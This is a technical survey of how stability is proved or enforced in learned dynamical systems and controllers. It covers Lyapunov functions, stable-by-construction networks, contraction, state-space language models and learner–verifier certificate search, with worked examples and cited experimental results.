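# Guaranteeing the stability of learned AI systems by construction or by training

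## Stability, safety and what a guarantee says

In engineering, a system is stable if it returns to its resting state after a disturbance. A pendulum with friction is stable because, after a push, it swings for a while and then hangs still. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to make machines behave this way, has had a method for proving stability since the 1890s. Stability is harder to guarantee for a learned system because its behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the system does well on data, and nobody knows in advance what those numbers will be.

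People try to keep such a system within bounds in two broad ways. They can design its structure so that a stated property holds for every state in a stated set, or prove that the property holds. Or they can train and instruct the system until it behaves well, then measure how well it behaves. The two approaches give different kinds of assurance.

### States, loops and resting points

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with any outside influence, determines what happens next. For a pendulum, it is the angle and the speed of rotation. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of learned robot control, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write this rule in time steps, with the next state a function of the present state, the command the robot receives and random noise. In continuous time, the rule is written ẋ = f(x),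 where x is the state and ẋ is its rate of change.

A controller chooses the command based on the state. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and reward, call it a policy. When the controller is connected to the machine, it sets every command, so the pair evolves by itself from any starting state. Engineers call the pair a closed loop and the path of its state a trajectory.

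An equilibrium is a state that the system stays in if it starts exactly there. A pendulum has one hanging down and another balanced upright, and after a small push it stays close only to the first. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if states that start near it stay near it and converge to it. Its region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to it. An invariant is a property that, once true of a system, stays true at every later step. The usual example is that the state lies in a given set, which is then called an invariant set.

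### Lyapunov's conditions

Solving a system's equations is rarely a workable way to prove that it converges. Tedrake (2024) points out in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, that even a pendulum with friction has no convenient formula for its angle over time. Its energy is much easier to analyze. Friction removes energy at a rate equal to the friction coefficient times the square of the speed, so the energy never rises, and the pendulum ends up at rest.

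The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov generalised this argument in his doctoral thesis of 1892. The function need not be a physical energy. Place the equilibrium at x = 0 and find a smooth function V such that, in some region around it:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x;
- V̇(x) < 0 for every x other than 0, where V̇(x) is the slope of V at x multiplied by f(x).

Such a V is a Lyapunov function, and its existence proves asymptotic stability. The second condition involves only the slope of V and the dynamics at a single state, so checking it doesn't require computing a trajectory.

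To see why the conditions suffice, suppose they hold throughout a bounded set of states on which V is at most some value ρ. To leave the set, the state would have to reach higher values of V, but V only falls, so the set is invariant. Since V is never negative, it must level off at some value c. If c were greater than zero, the state would stay forever in the shell where V lies between c and its starting value. The shell excludes the equilibrium, so V̇, being continuous, has a negative maximum −m on it. V would then fall by at least m per unit of time and eventually drop below c, a contradiction. So c is zero, and the state converges to the equilibrium because that is the only state where V = 0.

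Under the stronger condition that V̇ is at most −αV for some positive α, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt).

If a function V fails the conditions, the system may still be stable. The pendulum's energy fails the strict version because it stops falling for an instant at the top of each swing, where the speed is zero. Tedrake repairs the argument by noting that the pendulum cannot stay in such a state unless it is already at an equilibrium. Finding a suitable V is the hard part for most interesting systems, and an engineer who has not found one cannot conclude that the system is unstable.

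Tedrake works through a case small enough to check by hand: ẋ = −x + x³. Near zero the term −x dominates and pulls the state back. Further out the cubic term dominates and pushes it away. Take V = x²/2, whose slope is x. Then

V̇ = x(−x + x³) = −x² + x⁴ = −x²(1 − x²),

which is negative only for 0 < |x| < 1. Every start strictly between −1 and 1 therefore converges to zero, and the proof covers nothing else. Here nothing else deserves covering. A start at 0.9 falls to about 0.1 in three units of time, while a start at 1.1 runs off to infinity in less than one. The guarantee is local, and its boundary is part of what it guarantees. SciML's *Estimating the Region of Attraction*, a tutorial from an open-source scientific-computing project, uses the same equation as an exercise for neural networks that learn Lyapunov functions. The network trains on the interval from −2 to 2, and the correct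 answer is (−1, 1).

The guarantee also applies only to the equation used in the proof, and a real machine may follow a slightly different one. Tedrake multiplies the cubic term by an uncertain coefficient between 3/4 and 3/2. The same V then proves convergence for all those coefficients only where |x| is below √(2/3), about 0.82. If an engineer assumed the coefficient was 1 and started the machine at 0.9, the proof would be valid for the assumed equation, but the machine would diverge if the true coefficient were 3/2.

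### A bound in the formula, or a bound in the training

Now let training choose the dynamics. The smallest learned system of this kind has one parameter:

x(t+1) = a·x(t).

After t steps the state is aᵗ times its starting value, so it converges to zero from every starting value if and only if |a| < 1.

One designer sets a = tanh(θ) and lets training adjust θ. The hyperbolic tangent turns any real number into a value strictly between −1 and 1, so the system is stable for every θ, before training and after it, with good data or bad. This is stability by construction. (It holds in exact arithmetic, at least: a computer working in double precision rounds tanh(20) to 1.)

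Another designer leaves a free and adds a penalty to the loss, the score that training reduces, whenever |a| exceeds 1. Suppose the data favour a growing state, so that the loss without the penalty is (a − 1.05)², and the penalty is 0.06 times the excess of |a| over 1. The total is smallest at a = 1.02. Even if training finds this minimum, the state grows by 2% a step, which multiplies it by about 7.2 in 100 steps and by about 400 million in 1,000. A heavier penalty would bring a down to exactly 1, where the state neither grows nor shrinks, and a penalty that starts a little below 1 could bring a below 1. But this designer has to check a after training to know whether the state grows.

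The first designer does not have to check whether the trained model is stable, but the guarantee limits what the model can represent. If the process behind the data grows by 5% a step, no value of θ can reproduce it, so the model will be stable but wrong.

Larger networks show much the same trade-off. In *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) studied a small recurrent network, which carries a state from each step to the next. They derived an inequality on the network's parameters that is sufficient for a strong form of stability, in which the gap between two trajectories fades except for the part caused by differences in their inputs. They trained the network 30 times on data from a simulated pH reactor. Under plain training, the parameters never satisfied the inequality. With a penalty, the parameters satisfied it in a median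 of 80% of epochs (passes through the data). Methods that also moved the parameters back into a permitted set after every update raised the median above 90%, but with a significant loss of accuracy. The median was still below 100% because the permitted set enforces a weaker stability property.

The inequality is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so the networks trained without the penalty may have been stable anyway. From each run with a penalty, De Carli and colleagues kept only parameters that satisfied the inequality. The penalty makes training more likely to produce such parameters, but the claim that the final network is stable rests on checking the inequality.

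*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) applies a constraint similar to the tanh trick to looped language models, which send their internal state through the same block of layers several times. Each pass includes multiplying that state by a matrix, which plays the role of a. The relevant size of the matrix is its spectral radius, the long-run growth factor per step under repeated multiplication. The spectral radius reached 1 or more in training runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in runs that converged. Prairie and colleagues therefore made the matrix diagonal, with entries exp(−Δ·eˢ), where s is set by training. Each entry lies between 0 and 1 for any s, provided the step size Δ is positive. The constrained model trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while the unconstrained version did so at only one.

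This guarantee covers only the linear part of the update, not the attention layers or other nonlinear parts, so the evidence for the whole model's stability is experimental. The guarantee also concerns only the size of internal numbers and implies nothing about what the model writes.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Developers use other methods, such as fine-tuning and prompting, to shape what a language model writes. The model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. A program samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller body of chosen material, such as example answers or ratings of the model's own answers. This changes the model's parameters so that the wanted kind of reply becomes more likely. In prompting, a developer or user adds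 instructions to the text the model receives, which changes the probabilities but not the parameters.

Neither fine-tuning nor instructions can rule out a harmful reply the way tanh rules out values of a outside a fixed range. A standard language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with softmax, which takes the exponential of each score. An exponential is never zero, so fine-tuning can make a harmful reply extremely rare, but every string of tokens keeps some probability unless a separate rule removes it. The developer gets behavioural safety, a tendency to act safely that comes from fine-tuning or instructions, and has to test the model to learn how strong that tendency is.

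### For every state, with a probability, or in the tests so far

Brunke and colleagues grade safety methods by how strongly they ensure that a system satisfies a constraint. At the highest level, the system satisfies the constraint at every time step. At the middle level, it does so with at least a stated probability. At the lowest level, the method only encourages the system to satisfy the constraint, for instance through a penalty, so any claim about the outcome has to come from observation. People can therefore make three kinds of claims about a finished system: that a property holds for all states in a set, that it holds with a stated probability, or that it was observed in tests.

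Lyapunov's conditions establish a claim about all states in a set, so a single counterexample refutes it. The claim's assumptions are the set and the equation, both of which a person can read.

Probabilistic guarantees differ in what the probability applies to. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each constraint at each time step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter formulation, in which the state stays in the safe set over the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ. A per-step guarantee can be much weaker than this. A system that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step, independently, gets through 1,000 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time. Other formulations bound the expected total of violations over a run, which still allows a few runs to go very badly.

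Learning theory offers another probabilistic guarantee, the "probably approximately correct" bound, which limits, with high probability, the expected loss over the distribution that supplies the training data. In *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control*, a Caltech thesis on walking and hopping robots, Jimenez Rodriguez (2026) contrasts this bound with a Lyapunov certificate. The certificate applies to one controller on one robot, while the bound describes what a training procedure tends to produce. Jimenez Rodriguez argues that safety-critical uses often need the certificate.

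A claim based on tests describes what happened in the cases tried. For example, a tester might start the system with a = 1.02 at 1, run it for 30 steps and set an alarm to sound if the state reaches 2. The state reaches only about 1.81, so the system passes every time, even though the alarm would sound at step 36 if the run continued. If the tests resemble actual use, statistical methods can use a record of passes to bound the failure rate.

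A claim based on Lyapunov's inequality can still be only a test result. Jimenez Rodriguez trains networks by sampling states and penalising violations of the inequality at those states. Success at those samples is a test result, and the thesis needs a further verification step to show that a condition holds everywhere on the boundary of a set. A universal claim is not always preferable to a test result, because a proof about a poor model of a machine may be worth less than a long test record on the machine itself.

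### Converging and staying out of trouble

Stability means convergence and safety means never entering a bad set of states, so a system can have one without the other. With a = −0.9 and a starting state of 1, the one-parameter system goes to −0.9, then 0.81, then −0.729, and converges to zero. If states below −0.5 are dangerous, this system is stable but enters the dangerous set on its first step. With a = −1, the state alternates between 1 and −1 forever. It never converges, but it is safe if all the dangerous states lie outside the interval from −1 to 1.

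A Lyapunov function can sometimes prove both stability and safety, since each set on which V stays below a given level is invariant wherever the conditions hold. In the cubic example, a state that starts at 0.5 never goes beyond 0.5. When convergence doesn't matter, engineers use a barrier function, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and constrain its rate of change so that the system cannot leave that set. Usage of the two terms varies, and Brunke and colleagues count stability as one kind of safety constraint, alongside limits on states and commands, which is reasonable for a robot whose task is to stay on a path.

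Machine-learning writers often use "stability" in other senses. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, describe a line of work that defines it mainly as insensitivity to dataset shift, a difference between the data in training and the data in use. They contrast this with control theory's concern with dynamic systems. An ordinary image classifier, which maps a picture to a label, has no state that evolves from one picture to the next, so convergence doesn't apply to it, but it may still be quite sensitive to dataset shift. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) applies the word to the training run, and reports that models with high final performance can still show catastrophic instability under small perturbations during training. Readers therefore learn little from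 the claim that a model is "stable" unless the writer specifies what varies and what should stay the same.

### Four positions

Researchers who want assurance about a learned system take roughly four approaches. Some build stability into the model by choosing a form that has this property for all parameter values. Others train the model first and then use a verifier, a program that tries to prove the property for every input in a set or returns an input that violates it. A third group shapes the system's behaviour directly with fine-tuning and instructions, and relies on tests to measure how well this worked. A fourth leaves the learned component unchanged and enforces an invariant while the system runs, using a safety filter that changes each proposed action as little as possible.

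The positions are compatible. In one thesis, Jimenez Rodriguez builds structure into the architecture, trains on Lyapunov and barrier conditions, and learns inputs to barrier-based filters, calling the three strategies complementary.

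## The case for building stability into the model

People who build stability into a model want a guarantee that training cannot undo. A proof about one set of parameters no longer applies once fine-tuning changes them. Stability by construction needs only one proof because it holds whatever values the parameters take. The one-parameter system with a = tanh(θ) has this guarantee, but it can represent almost nothing. The argument for stability by construction therefore depends on whether much richer models can have the same guarantee and still fit real data.

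In *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, Manek and Kolter (2020) train two networks together, one for the dynamics and one for a Lyapunov function V, and use a formula to correct the dynamics so that V always decreases. This avoids the hard problem of finding a Lyapunov function for dynamics that are already fixed. Changing the dynamics so that a given V decreases is easy, and a designer is free to do this when the dynamics are a neural network in training.

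### Correcting the dynamics

Let f̂(x) be the velocity that an ordinary network proposes in state x. In several dimensions the slope of V is an arrow, ∇V, which points in the direction where V rises fastest. If the state moves with velocity f̂, V changes at the rate ∇Vᵀf̂, the sum of the products of matching components. Manek and Kolter require V to fall at a rate of at least αV, for some chosen α > 0. The velocities that meet this requirement fill one side of a flat boundary, and the correction moves f̂ to the nearest of them:

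f = f̂ − ∇V · ReLU(∇Vᵀf̂ + αV) / ‖∇V‖²

ReLU(s) equals s when s is positive and 0 otherwise, and ‖∇V‖ is the length of the arrow.

To prove that f meets the requirement, write s = ∇Vᵀf̂ + αV, the amount by which f̂ misses it. Multiply both sides of the formula by ∇Vᵀ. Since ∇Vᵀ∇V = ‖∇V‖², the denominator cancels and

∇Vᵀf = ∇Vᵀf̂ − ReLU(s).

If s ≤ 0, then f = f̂, and ∇Vᵀf̂ is already at most −αV. If s > 0, then ∇Vᵀf = ∇Vᵀf̂ − ∇Vᵀf̂ − αV = −αV. In both cases ∇Vᵀf ≤ −αV. The proof does not depend on how good f̂ is.

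For example, suppose V = ‖x‖²/2, so that ∇V = x, and α = 1. At x = (1, 0) the network outputs f̂ = (0.5, 1), which would move the state outward and sideways. Then V = 0.5 and ∇Vᵀf̂ = 0.5, so s = 1, and ‖∇V‖² = 1. The formula subtracts (1, 0) and gives f = (−0.5, 1). V now falls at a rate of 0.5, which equals αV, and the sideways velocity is unchanged. If the network had output (−2, 1), s would have been −1.5 and the formula would not have changed the output.

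### A function with one lowest point

The formula divides by ‖∇V‖², so it is undefined wherever V is flat. V is always flat at the equilibrium, where a programmer can set f to zero, but it must not be flat anywhere else. Manek and Kolter ensure this by making V convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and a smooth convex function is flat only where it takes its lowest value.

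An input-convex neural network is one whose output is a convex function of its input. Each layer computes

z(i+1) = σ(U·z(i) + W·x + b),

where the entries of U are never negative and σ is a convex function that never decreases. Suppose every entry of z(i) is convex in x. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, adding the linear term W·x keeps it convex, and so does applying σ. Every entry of z(i+1) is therefore convex as well, and the argument repeats up to the output. The restriction on U needs no policing during training, because softplus, a function with only positive values, can turn any raw weight into a permitted one.

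The output g(x) of such a network may have its lowest point anywhere. Manek and Kolter therefore use V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖², where σ is a smoothed ReLU that is zero at zero and never negative, and ε is a small positive constant. This V lies between ε‖x‖² and M‖x‖² for some constant M. Since V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), the distance to the equilibrium is at most √(M/ε)·e^(−αt/2) times its starting value. Trajectories from every starting state therefore converge to zero, for any networks with finite weights.

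### What the experiments found

Manek and Kolter first plotted an untrained model with random weights, and it was already stable. They then trained models on simulated pendulums with friction and up to eight links, and compared them with a plain network without the correction. On the eight-link pendulum, both models' prediction errors grew at first, but the corrected model's error fell towards the end of the run while the plain network's kept growing.

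The late improvement is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The simulated pendulum and every model in this class come to rest, so even an untrained model would eventually end up close to the true state. The corrected model must also be wrong about the upright equilibrium, because all its states converge to the hanging position.

In another test, Manek and Kolter compressed video frames into 320 numbers and trained a model of how those numbers change over time. Without the correction, the numbers soon diverged and the picture froze. The corrected model kept producing realistic frames over long runs, although the evidence is sample images rather than a score.

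Other researchers have extended the method. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) adapts it to systems that evolve in discrete time steps, using an explicit formula when V is convex and a numerical search otherwise. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) uses a similar projection to make the state approach a set instead of a single point.

Port-Hamiltonian networks, described in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025), use a different structure, taken from physics. They learn an energy function H and, without outside forces, follow ẋ = (J − R)∇H. The network computes J as S − Sᵀ and R as LLᵀ, where S and L can be any matrices. With these forms, J doesn't change the energy and R can only remove it, so H never rises, as in a pendulum with friction. That alone doesn't make a chosen equilibrium stable.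 Making H convex in its input can, but Drgoňa and colleagues warn that convexity may be too restrictive.

Their tutorial also includes a case where a guarantee by construction can become one by training. The method bounds the growth of a linear model by splitting its matrix into three factors and limiting the entries of the middle one. The bound holds only if the two outer factors are orthogonal, meaning they preserve lengths. One recipe builds orthogonality into the factors, but another only penalizes departures from it, which doesn't guarantee the bound.

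### Contraction

A model of an aircraft or a chemical plant has inputs, and while the inputs keep changing its state has no reason to settle. A more useful requirement is that the model should forget where it started. Take two copies, start them in different states x(0) and x′(0), and give both the same inputs. The model is contracting if there are constants K and λ, with λ below 1, such that

|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ K·λᵗ·|x(0) − x′(0)|

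for all starting states and all input sequences. For example, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) is contracting. The input u cancels when one copy is subtracted from the other, and the gap halves at each step.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, constructed a large class of contracting models. The state follows a linear rule with an added contribution from a set of neurons, whose outputs form the list w:

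x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B₁·w(t) + B₂·u(t) + b

w(t) = σ(D₁₁·w(t) + C₁·x(t) + D₁₂·u(t) + c)

Since w appears on both sides of the second equation, the computer has to find values of w that the equation returns unchanged. Such a solution is called an equilibrium, which gives the networks their name. The equation can replace an ordinary network with many layers. The class also includes every stable linear system.

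To prove contraction, Revay and colleagues use a Lyapunov function of the gap between two copies of the network. This function shrinks at every step if a certain matrix H, assembled from the weights, is positive definite, which means that vᵀHv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. Keeping the weights within this condition during training would normally require constrained optimisation, which is slow for large networks. Revay and colleagues instead let training adjust a matrix X without constraints, compute H = XᵀX + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number, and then calculate the weights from the blocks of H. This H is positive definite for every X, because vᵀHv = ‖Xv‖² + ε‖v‖².

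A model with one state and no neurons is small enough to check by hand. H is then a 2×2 matrix with h₁ and h₂ on the diagonal and h₁₂ off it, and the recipe gives

a = 2h₁₂ / (h₁ + h₂).

Because H is positive definite, h₁₂² is less than h₁h₂, which is at most ((h₁ + h₂)/2)², so |a| < 1. If X has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), then XᵀX has 1 and 5 on the diagonal and 2 off it, and a is about 4/6, or 0.67. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts parameters to reduce the loss, and it can move X anywhere without making the model unstable. The construction also ensures that the equation for w has exactly one solution, so, as the survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) notes, each input sequence and starting state produces a single trajectory.

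The same approach can limit a model's sensitivity, the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. Revay and colleagues tested this on vibration data from an F-16 fighter, using a shaker mounted on the wing to vibrate the aircraft and accelerometers on the structure to measure its response. All models had about 118,000 parameters. The table gives results for the variant of their network that is easiest to compute. The middle column shows the highest sensitivity found in a search for the worst input, so the true sensitivity lies between that value and the guaranteed limit.

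| Guaranteed limit on sensitivity | Largest sensitivity found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None chosen | 91.0 | 16.2% |

With a loose limit on sensitivity, the contracting network fitted the data slightly better than an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common recurrent design without any guarantee of stability. An earlier type of contracting network had an error of 24%. Contraction therefore seems not to have reduced accuracy here, though the strictest limit on sensitivity nearly doubled the error. However, vibrations in an airframe die out by themselves, so a contracting model suits this data particularly well.

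The main practical drawback is the time it takes to solve for w at every step. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes that calculation by replacing the neurons with an ordinary deep network, built so that it never enlarges a difference between two inputs. The linear part shrinks any difference that passes through it on the way back to the network, so the difference gets smaller each time it goes round the loop.

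Barbara and colleagues found that their networks ran 14.5 to 45.7 times faster than recurrent equilibrium networks across five tasks. On the F-16 data, a step took 12.6 microseconds instead of 283. Accuracy was similar overall, though slightly worse on the F-16 data and one image task, and better when estimating the hidden state of a simulated physical process. They compared only these two stable designs, so the results don't show how guaranteeing stability affects performance relative to an unconstrained network. Researchers are still working to reduce the computation such models need. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) concerns shrinking the state without losing either guarantee.

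### Stable states in language models

Some language models also carry a state from token to token. In a state-space model, the update is linear in the state, so it is fast to compute over long texts. Barbara and colleagues report that developers of large models have found built-in stability critical for preventing divergence over long sequences.

Mamba is a widely used family of state-space language models. Its layers follow

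x(t) = A(t)·x(t−1) + B(t)·u(t),

where A(t) and B(t) depend on the current token. A(t) is diagonal, and its entries have the same exponential form as those in Parcae, so they lie between 0 and 1. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that the largest Lyapunov exponent of such a layer is never positive. A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate, per step, at which the logarithm of a small gap between two trajectories grows. A small error in the state therefore cannot grow exponentially. This is a weaker property than contraction, because an exponent of zero allows a gap to last forever, as it does in the one-parameter system with a = 1.

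The theorem bears on whether developers can fine-tune Mamba with low-precision arithmetic, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. Halloran and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and two families of transformers (models built on attention layers), Pythia and OpenELM, in full and reduced precision. They then compared the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With one 16-bit number format, the full- and reduced-precision scores differed by an average of 0.10 percentage points for Mamba, 0.14 for Pythia and 0.54 for OpenELM. With another format, the differences were 0.18, 0.28 and 0.33. Before fine-tuning, Mamba had no clear advantage over Pythia. The results are consistent with the theorem, but the differences are small, and the transformers don't have the recurrence it describes.

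Like Parcae's constraint, the theorem has no bearing on whether the text is safe. Suppose a programmer swaps two entries in a Mamba model's output vocabulary, so that it writes "safe" wherever it would have written "unsafe". The state equation is unchanged and the theorem still holds, but the model now gives the opposite advice about whether a chemical is safe. A developer could also fine-tune the model on instructions for making poisons, and its states would remain stable, because the guarantee holds for all parameter values, whether the training that produced them was harmless or harmful.

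Stable states don't ensure that a small change in a prompt has a small effect on the text. A tiny change in the token scores can change which token the program picks. That token becomes the next input, so the runs on the original and altered prompts receive different inputs from then on. Halloran and colleagues leave robustness to adversarial inputs for future work.

### What a contracting model forgets

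A recurrent model stores information about the past only as differences in its state, and contraction erases those differences. If λ is 0.98, 13% of an input's influence remains after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 500. Keeping half of it for 10,000 steps would require a λ of about 0.99993. A contracting model cannot store a single bit indefinitely, because storing a bit requires two states that stay apart under the same inputs.

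Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, work out the consequence. They compare a contracting model with a copy that sees only the last k inputs. Suppose each step shrinks every gap by a factor of at least λ, and one input can move the state by at most B. The older inputs can then account for a difference of at most

B(λᵏ + λᵏ⁺¹ + …) = B·λᵏ/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.98 and B = 1, this drops below 0.01 at k = 422. A network that uses only a fixed window of the last 422 inputs could do almost the same job.

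If language needs longer memory than that, stable models should do worse on it. Miller and Hardt trained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs on language, music and travel queries, then retrained them while moving the weights back into a stable region after every update. They scored the word-level language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. Stability didn't worsen the simple networks' perplexity, which was 143.5 when stable and 146.7 when not, but it raised the LSTMs' from 95.7 to 113.2. On Bach chorales, the stable and unconstrained versions scored the same.

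Miller and Hardt reply that the LSTM gap doesn't show a need for instability. The condition they imposed on the LSTMs is sufficient for stability but much stricter than necessary, and they kept the training settings that worked best for the unconstrained version. They also examined the unconstrained LSTMs on real text, searching for pairs of states that would drift apart. The character-level model was contracting over about 80 steps and the word-level model over about 100, so the unconstrained models, which performed better, were also forgetting their earlier states.

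This is good evidence that those LSTMs' advantage didn't come from long memory. But it concerns networks with a single recurrent layer from 2018, and it cannot show that stability would sacrifice little performance in a task that does need long memory. The reply also relies on testing whether an LSTM contracts on the texts and states in a search, whereas the argument for building stability in was that nobody would have to rely on such a test. Instability did help in one experiment on short musical sequences, where the best models could enlarge a gap about 3.5 times in one step, but the benefit disappeared on longer sequences.

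Linear updates can also limit which tasks a model can solve. Barbara and colleagues cite findings that small nonlinear recurrent models can solve recall and state-tracking tasks that large linear ones cannot. State-tracking tasks require a model to follow how a situation changes. They add that few researchers have worked on stable nonlinear models at scale.

### A stable model and a stable system

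Manek and Kolter's formula makes a model stable by changing the model's velocity, but nobody can change a real machine's velocity that way. The model can be provably stable while the process it describes is not, as with the tanh model of a growing process. A forecaster who assumed the process was stable because the model was would be worse off than one with no guarantee. Manek and Kolter say their method covers only the simpler setting in which the whole dynamics are learned, not the design of a controller for known dynamics.

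Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, apply the same kind of correction to a robot's motor torques instead of its velocity. Their formula divides by the squared size of the torques' effect on V. In some states this effect is zero, so no choice of torque can make V fall. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that these states generally form a whole surface, not just the equilibrium. Their guarantee therefore also requires that V already falls fast enough by itself in these states.

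Learning the controller along with the model is one way to connect the two kinds of stability. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) trains a model, a controller and a Lyapunov function together, and uses a projection to make the model stable under that controller. The real machine is stable only if the model is close enough to it.

For a linear machine with known equations, Revay and colleagues can also guarantee the stability of the whole closed loop, with a contracting network as part of the controller. A standard linear controller stabilises the machine and runs a copy of the machine's equations to predict each measurement. The network receives only the prediction error and adds its output to the command. Since the copy receives the same command as the machine, the network's output affects both equally and leaves the error unchanged. No feedback loop passes through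 the network, so a contracting network cannot destabilise the machine, whatever its parameters.

In a simulated example, with commands limited to between −5 and 5, the network reacted strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones. It quickly drove the output to zero, which a linear alternative with the same limits failed to do. The guarantee depends on the copy being exact. If the real machine responds differently from the copy, the network's output affects the prediction error and the feedback loop closes again.

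## The case for training first and proving stability afterwards

Building stability into a model restricts its form before anyone knows what the task requires. An engineer can instead train a controller without this restriction and, once it works, look for a Lyapunov function V that certifies its stability. If V satisfies Lyapunov's conditions for the closed-loop dynamics, the closed loop is stable, whether an engineer derived V from physics or a computer found it by trial and error.

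Training first and proving stability afterwards separates finding a proof from checking it, and only the check has to be trustworthy. A bad training run wastes time, but it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false certificate. The proof also covers the controller together with the machine's equations, whereas Manek and Kolter's correction guarantees only that a model of the machine is stable.

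The certificate is usually a neural Lyapunov function, a network V that maps each state to a number. The training loss penalizes each sampled state where V isn't positive or doesn't decrease along the system's trajectory.

### Why a low loss is not a proof

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) points out that a loss of zero means only that the conditions hold at the training samples. A grid of samples can still support a proof if V̇ cannot change too quickly between grid points. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of V̇, so that V̇ differs between any two states by at most L times the distance between them, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. On a grid with spacing h, every state is within h/2 of a grid point, so V̇ can be at most L·h/2 higher than at that point. If V̇ is below −L·h/2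 at every grid point, it is negative everywhere in the region.

For the cubic system ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x²/2, V̇ = −x² + x⁴. Between −0.9 and 0.9, the slope of V̇ is at most 1.116 in size, so a grid with spacing 0.01 proves that V̇ is negative around a grid point only if V̇ is below about −0.0056 at that point. Grid points at least 0.08 from zero meet this condition, but closer ones don't, because V̇ is zero at the equilibrium and very small around it. The grid therefore proves that V decreases when |x| is between 0.075 and 0.9, but not when |x| is smaller. Halving the width of this unproved region takes about four times as many points.

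The time needed to check a grid of points rises steeply with the number of state variables. With 200 points per axis, a grid has 40,000 points in two dimensions and 6.4×10¹³ in six, the number of state variables for a drone flying in a vertical plane. A computer that checks a million points per second would finish the first grid in 0.04 seconds and the second in about two years.

### The learner and the verifier

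Most researchers avoid the grid by using counterexample-guided synthesis, which runs a learner and a verifier in a loop. The learner trains a candidate V on sampled states. The verifier then checks the whole region and either proves that V meets the conditions or returns states where V violates them. The learner adds these counterexamples to its data and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves the conditions or time runs out.

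Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, illustrate the loop with this system:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂

ẋ₂ = −x₂

Here x₂ decays to zero by itself, and x₁ eventually follows. But x₁ grows in size while x₂ is above 1. From the state (1, 10), x₁ rises to about 810 before falling.

Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system on the whole plane. The reason is that trajectories can travel far from the origin before converging to it. A trajectory that starts at (1, k) reaches x₂ = 1 with x₁ = e^(k−1)/k. V must fall along the way, so its value there must be less than V(1, k), which grows only like a power of k if V is a polynomial. But x₁ grows exponentially with k, so V would too, unless it didn't depend on x₁ when x₂ = 1. The same argument works for every positive x₂, so V could not depend on x₁ at all and would be zero along the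 whole x₁ axis, which a Lyapunov function can't be. The function ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² is a Lyapunov function for the system, because the logarithm offsets the exponential growth of x₁.

Yarbrough and colleagues look for V among networks of ReLU neurons instead. Their first candidate has eight neurons and covers the square from −10 to 10 in both coordinates. Each neuron switches between off and on along a line, and the eight lines cut the square into 16 regions. Inside each region, V is linear with slope (c₁, c₂).

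This makes both conditions easier to check. A linear function on a polygon takes its lowest value at a corner, so the verifier can establish that V is positive by evaluating it at the corners. To check that V decreases, it has to show that

V̇ = c₁(−x₁ + x₁x₂) − c₂x₂

is negative in the region. The only nonlinear part of this expression comes from the system itself.

Suppose c₁ = c₂ = 1 in the region around the diagonal. V̇ is −0.75 at (0.5, 0.5), as required, but it is 80 at (10, 10), so V rises there and the verifier returns (10, 10) as a counterexample. In the published example, ten of the 16 regions violated at least one condition, and the verifier returned counterexamples for all ten. The loop eventually found a certificate with two layers of eight neurons and 73 regions. The search took 8.3 seconds on average.

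That certificate doesn't prove that every trajectory starting in the square converges. The verifier checked that V decreases inside the square, but a trajectory can leave the square, as the one from (1, 10) does. That trajectory comes back, though the check doesn't prove that it will. Yarbrough and colleagues describe the system as asymptotically stable throughout the region they check. To prove a region of attraction from their result, an engineer would have to keep only a set of states where V is below some level, chosen low enough that the whole set lies inside the square.

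Ledesma Martin and Pauli include this step. They surround the verified region with a band too wide for a trajectory to cross in one time step, and find the lowest value of V in the band. A trajectory that starts inside the region with V below that value can never reach the band, because V only falls.

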